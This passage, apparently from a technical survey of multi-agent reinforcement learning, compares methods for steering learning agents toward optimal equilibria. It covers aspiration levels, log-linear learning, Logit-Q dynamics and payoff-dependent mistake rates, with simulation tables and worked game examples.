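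Yongacoglu and colleagues simulated a much smaller game, with two agents, two actions and two states. Four of its 16 joint policies are equilibria, and one of those four is optimal. In all four the agents have identical policies, so plain best replies from a random start would reach the optimum only about a quarter of the time. The table shows the share of time spent at the optimum under four versions of the method, two that learn the aspiration level from recent scores and two that use a preset level.

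| Aspiration level | What a dissatisfied agent does | γ = 0.05 | γ = 0.01 | γ = 0.005 | γ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | mostly best replies | 63.8% | 90.2% | 92.2% | 97.2% |
| Learned | always draws a random policy | 43.2% | 77.6% | 86.4% | 95.2% |
| Preset | mostly best replies | 64.8% | 90.8% | 96.0% | 98.4% |
| Preset | mostly keeps its policy | 24.2% | 56.4% | 72.0% | 91.4% |

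For the second row, a dissatisfied pair finds the optimum with probability 1/16 per phase, so agents without errors would achieve 45.9%, 80.7%, 89.3% and 97.7%, about three percentage points above the simulation. Limited memory may explain part of the gap. W was 50 in that version, and 50 random draws miss the optimal joint policy about 4% of the time, which would leave the agents with too low a standard.

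Best replies helped in this game. With γ = 0.01, agents that mostly used best replies spent over 90% of their time at the optimum under either kind of aspiration level. In the ten-agent game, the structure of the best-reply graph does not help agents reach the optimum.

A preset aspiration level allows a stronger guarantee. If every optimal joint policy meets all agents' levels and every other joint policy falls short of every agent's level, satisfied agents can keep their policies and experiment less and less. With phases that grow quickly enough, they settle permanently at an optimum with probability 1. But setting the level requires knowing roughly what the team can achieve. In the ten-agent game, any required reward between 0.5 and 1 would work. If agents were satisfied with 0.4, they could stop at any joint action with eight or more b's.

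### Agents that see everyone's actions

When agents can observe the joint action, they can estimate how good each joint action is in each state (its Q-value). They can then apply a rule such as log-linear learning separately in every state, with Q-values in place of rewards. This is difficult because the Q-values depend on what everyone will do later, so they keep changing while the agents learn.

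Zhang and colleagues resolve this for games with a fixed number of rounds by reasoning backwards. No rounds follow the last one, so there the agents face an ordinary game with fixed rewards, and their average reward in each state settles. These averages determine the Q-values in the round before, so those settle too, and so on back to the first round. The basic version uses the true transition probabilities, while a second version estimates them from sampled play.

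The outcome depends on which rule the agents use in each state:

- Log-linear learning selects the policy with the highest potential in games that have a suitable potential function, including all teams.
- The mood rule selects the policy with the highest total reward, provided that interdependence holds in every state and round.
- Pradelski and Young's rule selects the equilibrium with the highest total reward, if a deterministic one exists and interdependence holds in the same way.

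These results apply to the limit in which agents play forever and mistakes become vanishingly rare. Zhang and colleagues call the lack of convergence rates a major limitation.

The main example is a two-round game in which two players dig for treasure at one of two locations and make progress only if they choose the same one. The first location yields 1 near the surface and 0.5 deeper down. The second yields nothing near the surface and 2 deeper down. Digging twice at the first location earns 1.5 in total, digging twice at the second earns 2, and both plans are equilibria.

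The experimenters ran log-linear learning 100 times with the equivalent of β ≈ 11.5. The frequency with which both players started at the second location came close to 1; the exponential weights give about 99.7%. The players learned to give up an immediate reward for a larger one later, but they had only four joint actions to search in each state.

*Logit-Q Dynamics for Efficient Learning in Stochastic Teams* (Donmez, Unlu and Sayin, 2023) removes the fixed number of rounds. Its agents play indefinitely and discount later rewards. Whenever the game reaches a state, some agents revise their actions there by log-linear learning, and all agents update their Q-values for the joint action they have just seen. The Q-values change more and more slowly, which gives the agents' behaviour in each state time to adjust to them. This method therefore needs no phases in which everyone's policy stays fixed,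 unlike the algorithm with aspiration levels.

The method has four versions, which combine two choices. Either one random agent revises at a time, or each agent revises independently with a small probability. To estimate the value of a state, agents use either the average of all past joint actions there or only the most frequent one. Using only the most frequent joint action removes the effect of mistakes from the estimate, although agents still make mistakes in play.

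Donmez and colleagues prove that, in teams, the estimated Q-values and the estimated joint policy come close to the optimum with probability 1. The theorem assumes that every deterministic joint policy eventually leads from any state to any other. The error is zero if only one agent revises at a time and the agents use the most frequent joint action. In the other versions, the permitted error depends on how often agents make mistakes and how often they revise simultaneously.

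The experiment had three agents with two actions each, three states, a discount factor of 0.6 and the equivalent of β = 20. Each version ran ten times for a million steps. All four versions came close to the optimal values, even though the agents began with different Q-values. Independent revision produced noisier results at first.

For the version that averages past joint actions and lets one agent revise at a time, the theorem bounds the joint policy's shortfall from the optimum at 1.04 with these settings. Values in the experiment lay between 0 and 1, so this bound guarantees nothing, but the actual results were much better.

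Neither the theorem nor the experiment shows how long a larger team would take. If there is only one state and agents ignore future rewards, the method reduces to log-linear learning once they have learned the rewards. The waiting times in the earlier table then apply, so ten agents at all-b would need about 217,000 updates on average at β = 20. Each agent must also store a Q-value for every joint action in every state, which is 1,024 values per state for ten agents with two actions each.

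### When some of the candidates are cycles

Some games have sink sets with several members, and the agents may do better in one sink set than in another. In *Policy Evaluation and Seeking for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Best Response*, Yan, Duan and colleagues (2020) propose selecting among sink sets by ranking them on their worst case, which is the lowest average reward over any cycle the agents could follow inside the set. The average can give some agents more weight than others. An equilibrium counts as a cycle with one member.

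In the earlier game, the equilibrium (T, L) gives each agent 9, for a score of 9. The other sink set, a matching-pennies loop, scores 1.5, but best replies with inertia enter it from two-thirds of random starts. Uniform mistakes do not reliably correct this, because one mistake is enough to leave either sink set, so both are stochastically stable.

Yan and colleagues make the rate of mistakes depend on recent payoffs. A shared memory stores the last m joint policies and every agent's payoff from them. One randomly chosen agent at a time learns a best reply while the others keep their policies, but each agent instead draws a random policy with probability ε^κ. The exponent κ depends on the payoffs in memory, and good payoffs make these mistakes much rarer. The agents therefore leave (T, L) more slowly than they leave the loop.

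This method requires more shared information than the others because the memory contains everyone's policies and payoffs, but it does not require a team, a potential function or even an equilibrium. If one sink set scores highest and the designer knows a lower bound on its lead over the second-best, only joint policies in that set are stochastically stable. Without such a bound, the designer can still ensure that the selected policies score within any chosen tolerance of the best. The paper is theoretical and gives no waiting times.

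The ten-agent game shows why the size of the gap between the two rewards matters. The group leaves all-a after one mistake but leaves all-b only after nine. For all-a to be the more likely outcome, κ must be roughly nine times as large at all-a as at all-b, although the reward is only twice as large. If κ is 1 at all-b and ε is 0.1, an agent at all-a can then explore only about once in a billion updates. If the rewards were closer, κ would have to rise even more steeply with the payoffs.
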